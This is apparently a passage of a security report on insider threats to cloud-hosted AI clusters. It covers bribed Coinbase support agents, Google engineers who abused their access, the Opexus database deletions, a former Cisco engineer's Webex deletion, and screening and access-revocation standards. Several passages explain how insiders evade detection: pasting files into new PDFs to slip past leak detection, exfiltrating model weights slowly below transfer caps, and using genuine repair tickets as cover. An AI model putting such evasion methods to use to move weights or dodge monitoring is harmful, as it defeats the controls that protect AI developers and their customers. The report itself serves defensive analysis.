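Police in India had arrested one former support agent by late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025), and Coinbase's chief executive said more arrests would follow. American prosecutors have also pursued people who posed as Coinbase staff. A 23-year-old from Brooklyn received 12 years in prison for stealing $16 million from about 100 accounts, according to Law360's *$16M Coinbase Crypto Thief 'Lolimfeelingevil' Gets 12 Yrs*. Nobody has publicly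 shown that he used the records from Indore.

A purported member of the gang told Weiss and Roberts that it belonged to "the Comm", a loose network of English-speaking teenagers and young adults. Investigators have linked the network to the 2023 attacks on Las Vegas casinos. He said his team had bribed the agents, collected the data and passed it to others who specialised in deceiving customers. Two security researchers found him credible, though his account remains unconfirmed. If he was right, support desks should plan for a single network to use both bribery and deception, buying information from one agent and using it to fool another.

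### Controls for a deceived agent and for a bribed one

An identity check establishes whether a caller is the customer. A bribed agent may get around it by opening an account when nobody has called, or by recording that an accomplice passed the check. The agents in Indore only had to view an account and photograph the screen with a phone, without changing anything on the account.

| Control | Effect on a deceived agent | Effect on a bribed agent |
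|---|---|---|
| Agent asks the caller for proof of identity | Works if the agent asks and the proof is hard to obtain | None, because the agent can skip or falsify it |
| Software blocks a change until the customer confirms it | Works well | Works for changes, but not for reading records |
| Agent can open a record only for an assigned ticket | Small, because an impostor can open a ticket | Limits copying to the agent's own cases |
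| Alert when an agent opens unusually many records | Small, because the impostor needs only one account | Catches fast copying and misses slow copying |
| Software hides part of each record | Limits what the agent can give away | Limits what the agent can sell |
| Ban on phones at the desk | None | Makes photographs harder to take |

How well a volume alert works depends on how many agents share the copying. Spread evenly over the roughly 97 working days between 26 December and 11 May, the copying would have come to about 716 records a day. Two agents would each have had to copy 358, which should stand out on any support desk, while twenty would have had to copy only 36 each, which might pass for an ordinary day's work.

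Tying records to tickets helps with the second case because agents can no longer choose whom to look up. An agent can still photograph every record that comes with a legitimate ticket, but buyers who want a particular customer's record have to wait until that customer asks for help and the ticket goes to an agent they have bribed.

Agents can also get around software that blocks downloads, printing and copying to a USB drive by photographing the screen. A support desk can ban phones, but the ban is hard to enforce when agents work from home. It can also display a faint code for the logged-in agent across every page, so that a leaked picture can be traced to that agent. The code doesn't prevent the leak, but an agent who knows about it may refuse a bribe or ask for a larger one.

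Two later cases suggest that earlier detection can limit the number of customers affected. In 2025, Coinbase's security team caught another contractor who had improperly accessed the records of about 30 customers, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* (2026). Coinspeaker's *Kraken Says It Won't Negotiate Amid Extortion Threat* (2026) reports that two support workers at Kraken, a rival exchange, viewed client records without authorisation in separate incidents that together affected about 2,000 accounts. Both numbers are far below the 69,461 in the earlier Coinbase breach, though these workers may have tried to access fewer records.

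Kraken learned of its first case in February 2025 from a tip that a video of its internal systems was circulating on a criminal forum. It cut off the worker and tightened its controls, and about a year later it found another worker doing the same thing.

Dismissing one bribed agent doesn't stop the buyer from approaching another, so the formula for repeated calls applies here too. If one agent in a hundred would accept a bribe, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a group of 226 includes at least one who would. Background checks and better pay can lower the proportion, but a large desk will probably still employ somebody who would accept. Coinbase said it would open a support centre in the United States, where wages are higher. Higher wages raise the price of a bribe, but that matters less to a buyer who expects to make millions. Giving fewer agents access to valuable accounts would probably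 help more.

Requiring a supervisor's approval may not help either. If the complaint is right about the team leaders, the supervisor may have been part of the scheme.

### What a cloud support agent could open

A cloud provider's support agents also work on customers' accounts, some of which may control AI clusters. Agents' permissions differ between providers, and a careful provider withholds the most powerful ones from first-line staff. Support agents can typically do the following.

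| Action by the agent | What an attacker gains | Route to the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the second login factor | A login as that user, if the attacker also has the password | Direct, if the user administers the cluster |
| Change the account's owner or recovery email | Control of the whole account | Direct |
| Open a support session in the customer's systems | A view of those systems, or control over them | Direct, within the rights of the session |
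| Change a contact's phone number | The ability to answer the provider's call backs | Indirect, through a later request |
| Pass a ticket to an engineer or technician | Action by someone with more access | Indirect |
| Read tickets, bills and lists of machines | Names, current faults and the right vocabulary | Indirect, through a more convincing call |
| Suspend the account | An outage | None for theft, but it can halt a training run |

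The first three actions are the most dangerous because the attacker then needs no further help. Someone logged in as the developer's administrator can open the storage where the cluster saves its checkpoints. On many clouds, the administrator can also share a copy of a disk with another account at the same provider. The copy may bypass the developer's own gateway, so a cap on outgoing traffic there would not slow it. Encryption helps only if the stolen login cannot use the key, and many administrators can use it because someone has to be able to restore backups.

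A provider may leave the indirect actions to its most junior agents because they look harmless, but the theft at Coinbase shows why that is risky. An agent who can only read tickets can tell a buyer which engineer at the AI developer reported a fault yesterday, on which machine, and in what words. A caller who mentions all three will sound genuine. Training material can also help a caller sound genuine, because it may contain the questions that agents ask to verify callers.

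The provider can add a delay to the direct actions. For example, a change of owner could take effect only after 72 hours, with the software notifying every administrator on the account at the start. Any administrator who read the message in that time could stop an impostor. Coinbase advises customers to use a related safeguard, a list of approved wallets to which their account may send coins. A cloud account could have a similar list of places to which it may copy storage, with a delay before any new entry takes effect.

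Delays hurt a customer who is really locked out, especially during a failure that costs money every hour, and an impostor will claim to be in that position. An AI developer can avoid this problem by registering several administrators, each with a spare hardware key in a safe. It would then almost never need the support desk to reset anything, so the provider could treat any reset request in its name as suspicious. Small customers may not have enough staff for this, but a company that rents thousands of accelerators does.

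To guard against bribery, the provider can limit access to a developer's account to a small named support team and let the developer approve each support session before it opens. A team of five is easier to supervise than several hundred agents, but a briber then has only a few people to look for, and each of them can reveal more than an ordinary agent could. The provider therefore has a reason to keep the team's names off public profiles and out of emails to customers.

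## Two Google engineers: private accounts read in 2010, AI cluster designs taken from 2022

Engineers at a cloud provider often have more access to customers' systems than support agents do, and they can use it without deceiving or paying anyone. Two engineers at Google, which rents AI clusters to other companies, abused the access their jobs gave them. David Barksdale read users' private messages, and Google dismissed him in 2010. Linwei Ding began copying confidential designs of Google's AI data centres in 2022, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

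### Barksdale's access to users' accounts

Barksdale's job as a site reliability engineer in Google's office in Kirkland, Washington, gave him access to users' accounts. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Fires Engineer For Privacy Violations*, engineers in that job could log in to people's Gmail and chat accounts to find the cause of a fault. IAPP's *Site Engineer Fired for Accessing Accounts* (2010), a notice from an association of privacy professionals, describes access to databases of users' emails, chat logs and other files.

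He used this access against at least four minors, whom he had met through a technology group in the Seattle area. Chen (2010) broke the story in *Gawker* and reported that the spying had gone on for months. Barksdale looked at contact lists, and when one user blocked him in a chat program, he removed the block himself. According to ITPro's *Google fires engineer for breaking privacy policy*, he may have done it only to impress friends and colleagues. Google declined to confirm any details to the Los Angeles Times (*Google fires employee for snooping on users*), but Kincaid (2010) noted in TechCrunch that its public statement did not deny any of them.

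Google learned of the abuse from the teenagers' parents. eCampus News' *Google engineer fired for accessing teens’ Gmail, chat logs* (2010) reports that Barksdale had taunted the teenagers with what he found, and that Google quietly fired him in July 2010 after their parents complained. If he had read the messages and said nothing, the parents would have had no reason to complain, and he might have continued for much longer.

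Google said in its statement that it carefully controls how many employees have access to its systems. Barksdale was already one of those employees, though a small group is easier to watch. Above the Law (2010), a legal news site, mentions that Google had earlier dismissed another engineer for snooping.

An AI developer's weights are exposed to the same kind of misuse wherever a provider lets its engineers log in to customers' machines to trace faults. The Barksdale case is direct evidence that a provider's engineer used access meant for repairs to read customers' data for months before the company acted. It doesn't show which providers still allow such access, because it is sixteen years old and involved consumer accounts, and some providers have since designed servers with no operator login.

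### Ding's access and what he copied

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on software that helps GPUs run AI jobs efficiently, both for Google and for customers of Google Cloud. Google Cloud leases part of its supercomputing data centres to companies that train their own models there. Ding's job entitled him to read confidential documents about the hardware and the software that manages it.

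On 21 May 2022 he began uploading such documents to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network. Prosecutors wrote that this method helped him evade immediate detection, but did not explain why. A likely reason is that leak-detection software often recognises a document by its label, storage location or hash, and a new PDF made from pasted text shares none of these with the original.

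The trade secrets fell into seven categories. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the machines that hold TPUs and GPUs, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between them. None included model weights or customer data.

Accounts differ on how much was stolen. Prosecutors first spoke of more than 500 files, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and later of more than 1,000. The US Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, put the stolen confidential material at more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites Reuters for a total of about 14,000 pages, only 105 of which contained trade secrets.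 Even 14,000 pages of text, at 3,000 characters a page, fill only about 42 megabytes. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is more than 20,000 times as large.

In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company that had offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI clusters. One of its documents mentioned the founders' experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

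Ding took documents he had permission to read, so his case does not show that he or his colleagues could reach a Google Cloud customer's model weights. An engineer may know how a cluster assigns jobs without having permission to open a job's memory. The designs might help an attacker look for weaknesses in the network card or the management software, but prosecutors did not accuse Ding of using them that way.

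The two sides at the trial disagreed about how many other people could have done the same. According to the indictment, Google restricted the documents to employees whose duties related to them. The defence argued that a large number of employees and contractors could open many of them, Infobae reports. The guilty verdict doesn't settle this, because a company can share a trade secret with many of its staff and still keep it from outsiders.

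### Nineteen months from first upload to discovery

According to the US Department of Justice, Google had a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of its network. Google also logged employees' uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and it collected badge scans, login addresses and two-factor logins in a database that both software and human analysts checked for signs of misuse. Ding still continued uploading until 2 May 2023, and Google did not find those uploads until about 29 December, some 19 months after the first. The 1,000 files average about three a day over the 346 days of copying, which a rule that looks for unusual volume would probably miss.

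Ding first drew Google's attention by uploading more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. He did not mention the earlier thousand files or either Chinese company. According to the department's announcement of the verdict, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

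Google left Ding's network access in place for three weeks after the interview on 8 December, although it already knew that he had moved files to a personal account. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. Google cut off his access only when it learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched the history of his network activity, which it could have done on 8 December, and found a year of uploads. Google's security staff collected his laptop on 4 January, and the FBI searched his home two days later.

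### A badge in California and its owner in China

On the day it cut off Ding's access, Google also reviewed camera footage from the entrance to his building. Prosecutors say it showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would seem to be at the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* calls the helper an intern. The scans fell on a Monday, a Wednesday and a Friday, so they looked like the attendance of someone who works partly from home.

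The last scan took place on the day Ding gave the investigator his explanation. If Google had checked the footage that day, it would have found that someone else was scanning Ding's badge while he was on another continent.

Google's software automatically sent the security team an "Impossible Location Signal" if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the same employee's account logged in from another. The false scans could have exposed Ding if he logged in from China on the same days. The indictment doesn't mention whether he did, or whether the signal appeared. An accomplice can avoid such a check by leaving the absent person's laptop running in the office, so that the absent person can control it from abroad and the login comes from the expected address.

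Ding may have had a practical reason to hide his trip. Google automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to China and a few other countries, and it told staff to report remote work from abroad. An employee who seemed to be in California would avoid questions from a manager, though a login from a Chinese address could still expose him.

### The verdict, the sentence and the appeals

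On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Of the two offences, only economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Mint quotes his order as applying this to May 2022 to April 2023, when the charged copying took place. The indictment's specific evidence that Ding wanted to help China, such as his application to a government talent programme, dates from November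 and December 2023, after the charged copying.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for the seriousness of the theft.

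Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), while MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related firms and the start-up programme that had funded Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

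### What access logs and badge records can prove

Investigators can tell from a badge record that a card was used at a certain time, and from an access log that somebody used a certain account, often from a known device and address. They still have to establish who held the card or typed the password, and what that person wanted. An outsider with a stolen card depends on nobody checking his identity, but a technician or engineer with a real task can use his own card and account, because the record of his visit looks the same whether he repairs the machine or steals from it.

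| Record | What it can establish | How someone with a legitimate reason defeats it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge scan | Where a card was, and when | Asks a colleague to scan the card, or follows one through the door | Camera footage and the staff rota |
| Login log | Which account someone used, and from which device and address | Logs in for a real fault and does something extra | The repair ticket and the commands typed |
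| File-access log | Which account opened a file | Opens only files that the job allows | What colleagues in the same job open |
| Transfer log | The size and destination of data that left the network | Converts the files, sends a little at a time, or carries out a drive | Running totals for each person, and the inventory of drives |

McConnell (2026), a lawyer commenting on the Ding case in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, observes that people who commit such thefts often stay within their permissions and use routine credentials and approved tools. A provider can look for unusual but permitted behaviour, but innocent engineers also behave unusually, and they far outnumber thieves.

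The size of this problem follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of logins that are malicious, *d* the chance that the software flags a malicious login, and *f* the chance that it flags an innocent one. The share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose one login in a million is malicious, and the software catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Then only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. If the provider's engineers log in to customers' machines 4,000 times a day, its analysts receive 40 alarms a day and could work for most of a year without seeing a real one. If the software flagged only one innocent login in 100,000, they would receive an alarm about every three weeks, and one in twelve would be real, so they would probably read each one carefully.

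A provider can get closer to the lower rate by matching every login to a repair ticket and flagging only the logins that have none. Barksdale would have needed a ticket for each teenager's account. But an engineer who wants a customer's model weights can wait for a real fault on the right machine, and in a large cluster he won't wait long. To catch him, the provider has to record the commands he runs after logging in and have someone who understands them compare them with the repair.

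Weights are much bulkier than Ding's documents, so their theft is more likely to show up in a transfer log. But a thief as patient as Ding could spread a one-terabyte model evenly over 346 days and send only 2.9 gigabytes a day, less than many people use to watch films. That is under 0.3 megabits a second, so even a cap of one megabit a second would not stop it. Detecting it would take a running total for each account and destination, because each day's transfer would fall below a daily limit. By the end, the model would be almost a year old, and a newer one might be a cheap substitute.

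### The lack of a public case of stolen weights

As of late October 2026, there seems to be no public case of a provider's staff stealing a customer's model weights or checkpoints, though a case in a local court or a small trade publication may have escaped wider notice. Among the prosecutions that drew attention, Ding's comes closest, but he took the provider's own designs. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against an OpenAI employee accused of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Those allegations are unproven, and they concern a developer's own employee and recorded speech.

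The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, partly because the known abuses came to light when those involved drew attention to themselves. Barksdale told his victims what he had read. The criminals who bribed Coinbase's support agents sent a ransom demand. Ding presented himself at an investor conference as the head of a rival company. Someone running a copied model in private would do none of these things.

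The public may not hear of a case even after the company discovers it. Google fired Barksdale in July 2010, and this became public in September only because a reporter found out. American breach notification laws generally cover personal data, which is why Coinbase had to report its breach to the authorities in Maine. Model weights are not personal data, so a provider might have to tell only the customer, under a private contract, and both companies might prefer to keep quiet. Prosecution also takes time. Almost two years passed between Ding's first upload and his first indictment in March 2024, so a theft that began in 2025 could easily still be unknown to the public.

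The more likely a theft is to become public, the more the absence of reported thefts should reassure an AI developer. Suppose someone believes there is a 30 per cent chance that a provider's employee has stolen a customer's weights, and a 20 per cent chance that such a theft would be public by now. Hearing of none should lower the first figure only to about 26 per cent (0.30 × 0.80, divided by the sum of 0.30 × 0.80 and 0.70). If the chance of a theft becoming public were 90 per cent, the first figure should fall to about 4 per cent.

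How likely a theft is to become public also depends on what the thief plans to do with the model. A criminal who sold a stolen model widely or put it online would probably be noticed, because the developer could compare the copy's answers with the original's. A foreign state that ran the model only on its own machines could keep the theft hidden for years.

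## Screening and dismissal: the Opexus database deletions of 2025

No public account mentions a criminal record for Barksdale or Ding before Google hired them, so an ordinary background check would probably have cleared both. Opexus, a software company in Washington, hired twin brothers as engineers after both had served prison sentences for computer crimes. On 18 February 2025 it dismissed them in an online meeting. It shut one out of its network but left the other connected, and within about an hour he had deleted about 96 government databases.

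Opexus supplies more than 45 federal agencies with software for managing audits, investigations and requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Some agencies run the software on their own servers, while others store their data on Opexus's servers in Ashburn, Virginia. Opexus's engineers therefore administered servers holding other organisations' data, as a cloud provider's engineers do.

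### A seven-year check and convictions from eight years before

In June 2015 Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had both been government contractors, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into computers, including a government one. Muneeb received three years and three months in prison and Sohaib two years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Sohaib used an IT support job at the State Department to take passport and visa information. The brothers also planned to install a device at the department that would give them remote access to its systems.

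Opexus hired Muneeb on 2 October 2023 and Sohaib on 27 March 2024. It told CyberScoop (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*) that it had run a seven-year background check on each brother, in line with government and industry standards, but that "additional diligence should have been applied". By its own account, the checks missed the brothers' convictions and Opexus hired them without knowing about them.

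The screening may have missed the convictions because both brothers had pleaded guilty more than eight years before Opexus hired them, and a check that goes back seven years from hiring would leave those convictions out. American screening firms often use a seven-year window, partly because federal law bars them from reporting most older arrests for jobs that pay less than $75,000. The federal limit does not cover convictions, though some states restrict those too. CyberScoop points out that a web search on either name would have brought up the old news reports.

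Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. That would have revealed both brothers' convictions, but not if they had applied two years later.

Sohaib also seems to have started work before the government had finished vetting him. He told Bloomberg that Opexus hired him on the understanding that certain clearances would come through. He said they never did, and that the company kept moving him between tasks. He worked there for nearly 11 months.

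The convictions came to light when Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC required its own background check, found the criminal records and warned Opexus's chief information security officer that the brothers were insider threats. By then Muneeb had worked at Opexus for about 16 months.

The brothers had already begun to misuse their access. On 1 February 2025 Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint through a website that Opexus maintained for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Sohaib looked it up in the database and gave it to him, and someone then used it to get into that person's email. Sohaib could do this because the database stored the password in readable form. Systems normally store only a hash, so that even an administrator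 cannot simply read the password.

### The hour after the dismissal

The US Department of Justice set out the sequence in its superseding indictment of January 2026. All times are approximate.

| Time on 18 February 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses both brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account; his VPN connection is also off |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to log in and fails; Muneeb logs in and tells him so |
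| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb blocks other users from an agency's database, then gives the command to delete it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a database that the Department of Homeland Security was using |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, with about 96 databases gone |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies 1,805 EEOC files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

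Ninety-six databases were deleted in 56 minutes, an average of one every 35 seconds. If an analyst had noticed the first deletion and spent ten minutes finding out whom to call, about 17 more databases would have been deleted in that time.

Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the breach, earlier counted 34 deleted databases, according to a report cited by Claims Journal. Mandiant also placed the start of the deletions during the meeting with human resources. The figure of 96 is more likely to be correct, because prosecutors had several months longer to examine the evidence before they first gave it in a November 2025 indictment, and the department repeated it after the trial. The accounts may differ on timing only because the meeting continued after the brothers had heard the decision.

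Opexus has admitted that it mishandled the dismissals and says it retrained its human resources staff, but it has not said publicly why it closed Sohaib's access but left Muneeb's open. According to the Department of Justice, Sohaib's conviction led the company to dismiss both brothers. Whoever prepared the dismissals may have listed only Sohaib.

After the meeting, Sohaib emailed dozens of government employees. He claimed that Opexus let people without clearances work on their data and that everyone there opened the databases with the same username and password. He had an obvious grievance, and the FBI looked into his claims. If the password claim is true, the shared password would keep working after an employee was dismissed unless the company changed it for everyone.

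Some of the data was never recovered. Several agencies told people who had filed FOIA requests in the four days from 14 February that their requests were lost, which suggests the newest usable backup was about four days old. Opexus told customers it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive information, although Mandiant found that Muneeb had copied the 1,805 files. Experts at one affected agency said the contradiction raised serious concerns about Opexus's honesty. Customers whose data is on a provider's machines have few ways to learn what an insider took except from the provider.

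### Pleas, a trial and sentences still to come

On 15 April 2026 Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The wire fraud counts concerned a separate scheme in which, prosecutors said, he moved about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network to computers he controlled, tried them on other websites and got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb has since written from prison asking to withdraw his plea.

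Sohaib signed a plea agreement on the same day but backed out during the hearing. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) records that he answered no when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice. The judge later let prosecutors use the statement of facts Sohaib had signed. On 7 May a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The indictment had also charged him with witness tampering, but the department's announcement of the verdict does not mention that charge.

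Sohaib faces up to 21 years in prison. The department first announced that he would be sentenced on 9 September 2026, but its case page, updated in July, lists a hearing on 16 December, and it is unclear from the page which brother the hearing concerns. No sentence for either brother seems to be public.

### Ramesh: a key that outlived the job

Muneeb kept his access for about an hour too long. Sudhish Ramesh, a former engineer at Cisco, the American network equipment maker, got into the company's cloud systems five months after he resigned in April 2018. He had worked on the team that ran the servers Cisco rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for Webex Teams, its video meeting and messaging service. On 24 September 2018, he ran code from his own Google Cloud account that deleted 456 of the service's virtual machines. ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*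 reports that he used his AWS key, a long secret code that lets a program send commands to a cloud account.

More than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts stopped working for up to two weeks. Vumetric's *Former Cisco Employee Sentenced to Prison for Webex Hack* (2020) puts the cost at roughly $1.4 million in employees' time and more than $1 million in refunds to customers. Ramesh pleaded guilty to entering the system without permission and recklessly causing damage. In December 2020 a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and fined him $15,000, according to News India Times' *San Jose man of Indian origin sentenced for damaging Cisco network*.

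Cisco presumably closed Ramesh's office accounts when he left, but closing them does not disable a cloud key. AWS checks whether the key is valid but cannot tell whether the person using it still works for the customer. An AI developer that rents a cluster has the same problem with its own former staff, and with the provider's former staff, whose keys it cannot see.

Ramesh resigned, which normally gives an employer some notice, while the Akhters lost their jobs in a single meeting. A company that hurries to close accounts only when it dismisses someone would not have hurried to close Ramesh's.

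### What it takes to remove someone's access

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security requirements that federal agencies must apply to their systems and many companies adopt voluntarily. When someone leaves, its control PS-4 requires the organisation to disable the person's access within a period the organisation sets, revoke their passwords, keys and badges, hold an exit interview, take back equipment and keep control of the data they managed.

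The length of that period matters. If Opexus had set it at one hour, it could have met the rule by closing Muneeb's account at 5:50 p.m., two minutes before the deletions ended. A better order, which NIST's guidance on PS-4 mentions for some dismissals, is to disable the account before telling the person. Opexus would have had to do this for both brothers before the call began.

According to the indictment, Muneeb copied the EEOC files from the laptop itself rather than from Opexus's servers, so closing the network account would not have protected them. To prevent the copying, Opexus would have needed to lock the laptop remotely or block USB drives. Both brothers kept their laptops after the online meeting, and three days later somebody reinstalled the operating systems, which destroyed evidence. On 24 February Muneeb drove to Texas with an identity card issued by a government agency.

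An engineer may hold many separate credentials, such as a VPN login, cloud keys, database passwords, a BMC account and a door badge. If someone has *k* of them and the company removes each with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it removes them all is

qᵏ

If a departing engineer has 20 credentials and the chance of revoking each is 99 per cent, the chance of revoking them all is about 82 per cent, so nearly one engineer in five would keep a working credential. A company can reduce the number it must revoke separately by tying every system to one central account, so that closing that account ends access to them all. It can also replace permanent keys with credentials that expire after an hour or a day. Expiry would have stopped Ramesh, but not Muneeb, who needed less than an hour.

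Because some access will survive dismissal, a provider also has to limit what one login can destroy. In February 2026 the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), which oversees health, education and labour, asked Opexus what safeguards it had against deletion. An obvious one is to freeze any account that deletes five production databases within ten minutes, which would have limited the loss to about five databases instead of 96. The provider can also keep deleted data recoverable for a week, under a login that the engineer who deleted it doesn't have. This would let an AI developer recover checkpoints that a dismissed engineer had deleted, but it wouldn't remove copies he had already made.

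### The main screening standards

Opexus held a certification under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. According to the Senate HELP Committee's letter, FedRAMP requires contractors to have policies for screening their personnel. Its requirements come from SP 800-53, where control PS-3 requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them under conditions the organisation sets. PS-3 doesn't specify how many years back the screening must go, so a company can follow its screening policy and still miss a conviction that anyone could find online.

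Other standards are more specific.

| Standard | What the check covers | Who applies it to contractors | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST PS-3 and PS-7 | Whatever the organisation decides | The organisation, through its contracts with outside firms | As the organisation decides |
| US public-trust investigation | Identity, past jobs, finances, and fingerprints against FBI records | The agency that needs the work orders the check and judges the result | Traditionally every five years; continuous checks of records are replacing this |
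| FBI policy on criminal-justice data | Fingerprints against state and national records | The police or justice agency, including for its cloud provider's staff | Varies; an FBI service can report new arrests |
| UK Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, about three years of employment, unspent convictions | The contractor's employer, as the government contract requires | Usually once, at hiring |
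| British Standard BS 7858 | Identity, right to work, usually five years of history, finances, criminal record | The employer, often because a customer's contract requires it | Usually once, around hiring |

A public-trust investigation is for government jobs in which someone could do moderate or serious harm but doesn't handle classified information. Jobs that do involve classified information need a full security clearance, and the Defense Department adds its own citizenship rules. A fingerprint search should have found the Akhters at once, because it has no seven-year window and does not depend on the name an applicant gives.

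A BPSS check might not have revealed Sohaib's conviction. Under British law many convictions become "spent" after a time, and the basic criminal record check shows only unspent ones. In England and Wales a prison sentence of between one and four years is generally spent four years after it ends. A two-year British sentence starting in October 2015, like Sohaib's, would have been spent by late 2021, more than two years before Opexus hired him. The British government uses more thorough vetting for more sensitive work.

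The PS-7 control covers other companies' staff. It requires an organisation to set screening requirements for its outside providers, check that they comply and have them report when someone with access leaves or changes jobs. A developer that rents space in a colocation building needs those reports because its visitor list may still include a technician whom the building's owner dismissed last week.

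No general law in the United States or Britain requires a company to apply any of these standards to a private AI cluster. The developer has to write them into its contract with the provider, and the provider has to pass the same terms to the firms that supply its guards, cleaners and repair engineers. The developer seldom sees the provider's contracts with those firms. Like the FDIC, it could instead require its own check of each person before they touch its machines. But a private company cannot order a public-trust investigation and usually has to rely on a commercial screening firm. Some draft standards for AI clusters propose stricter vetting for people with more access.

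### What private employers may ask

American employers need an applicant's written consent to use an outside screening firm, and they must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Federal contractors generally may not ask about criminal history until they have made a conditional offer, although the law exempts some sensitive jobs. Many states and cities apply a similar rule to private employers. When checking identity papers, an employer may not demand extra documents from a worker because of that person's citizenship or national origin.

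Intelligence agencies use lie detectors on their staff, but US law forbids most private employers from doing so. The scientific evidence that lie detectors work is weak, so AI companies probably lose little by not using them. In Britain, applicants for most private jobs need not reveal spent convictions.

Besides protecting privacy, these rules help people with old convictions find work, which makes it easier for them to stay out of trouble. Most of them never go on to destroy an employer's data. The Akhter case shows that an old computer crime can be a serious warning about someone who will run other people's servers. It doesn't show how often such a record predicts misconduct, because honest employees with a record don't make the news. The law leaves employers much freer to limit what an engineer can do than to ask about his past, and limits on access also protect against people without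 a record.

### First offenders and later recruits

Of the five dishonest engineers described so far (Barksdale, Ding, Ramesh and the two Akhters), only the Akhters had a known previous conviction. Five well-publicised cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are consistent with the limits of a criminal record check, which finds only offences that a court has recorded. Someone who has never offended, or whom the police have never caught, passes the check.

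People also change after they are hired. Ding had been at Google for three years when he uploaded the first documents. Coinbase's support agents later took bribes that a check on their first day could not have predicted. A financial check may show heavy debts, which could make a bribe more tempting, but an employee may also fall into debt after being hired. No check of the employee reveals that someone has begun to threaten his family.

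Repeating a background check helps only with events that leave a record. If an employer repeats the check every five years and an arrest is equally likely at any time, the employer learns of the arrest two and a half years later on average. Continuous checks could cut that delay to days, but they would not have exposed Ding during his year of copying, because nobody had arrested him.

### False identities: North Korean remote workers

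A background check is useful only if it covers the right person. For several years North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, where they earn money for the government and sometimes steal data. They apply under stolen or borrowed identities. If the name and Social Security number belong to a real American with a clean record, the screening firm accurately reports that person's record instead of the applicant's.

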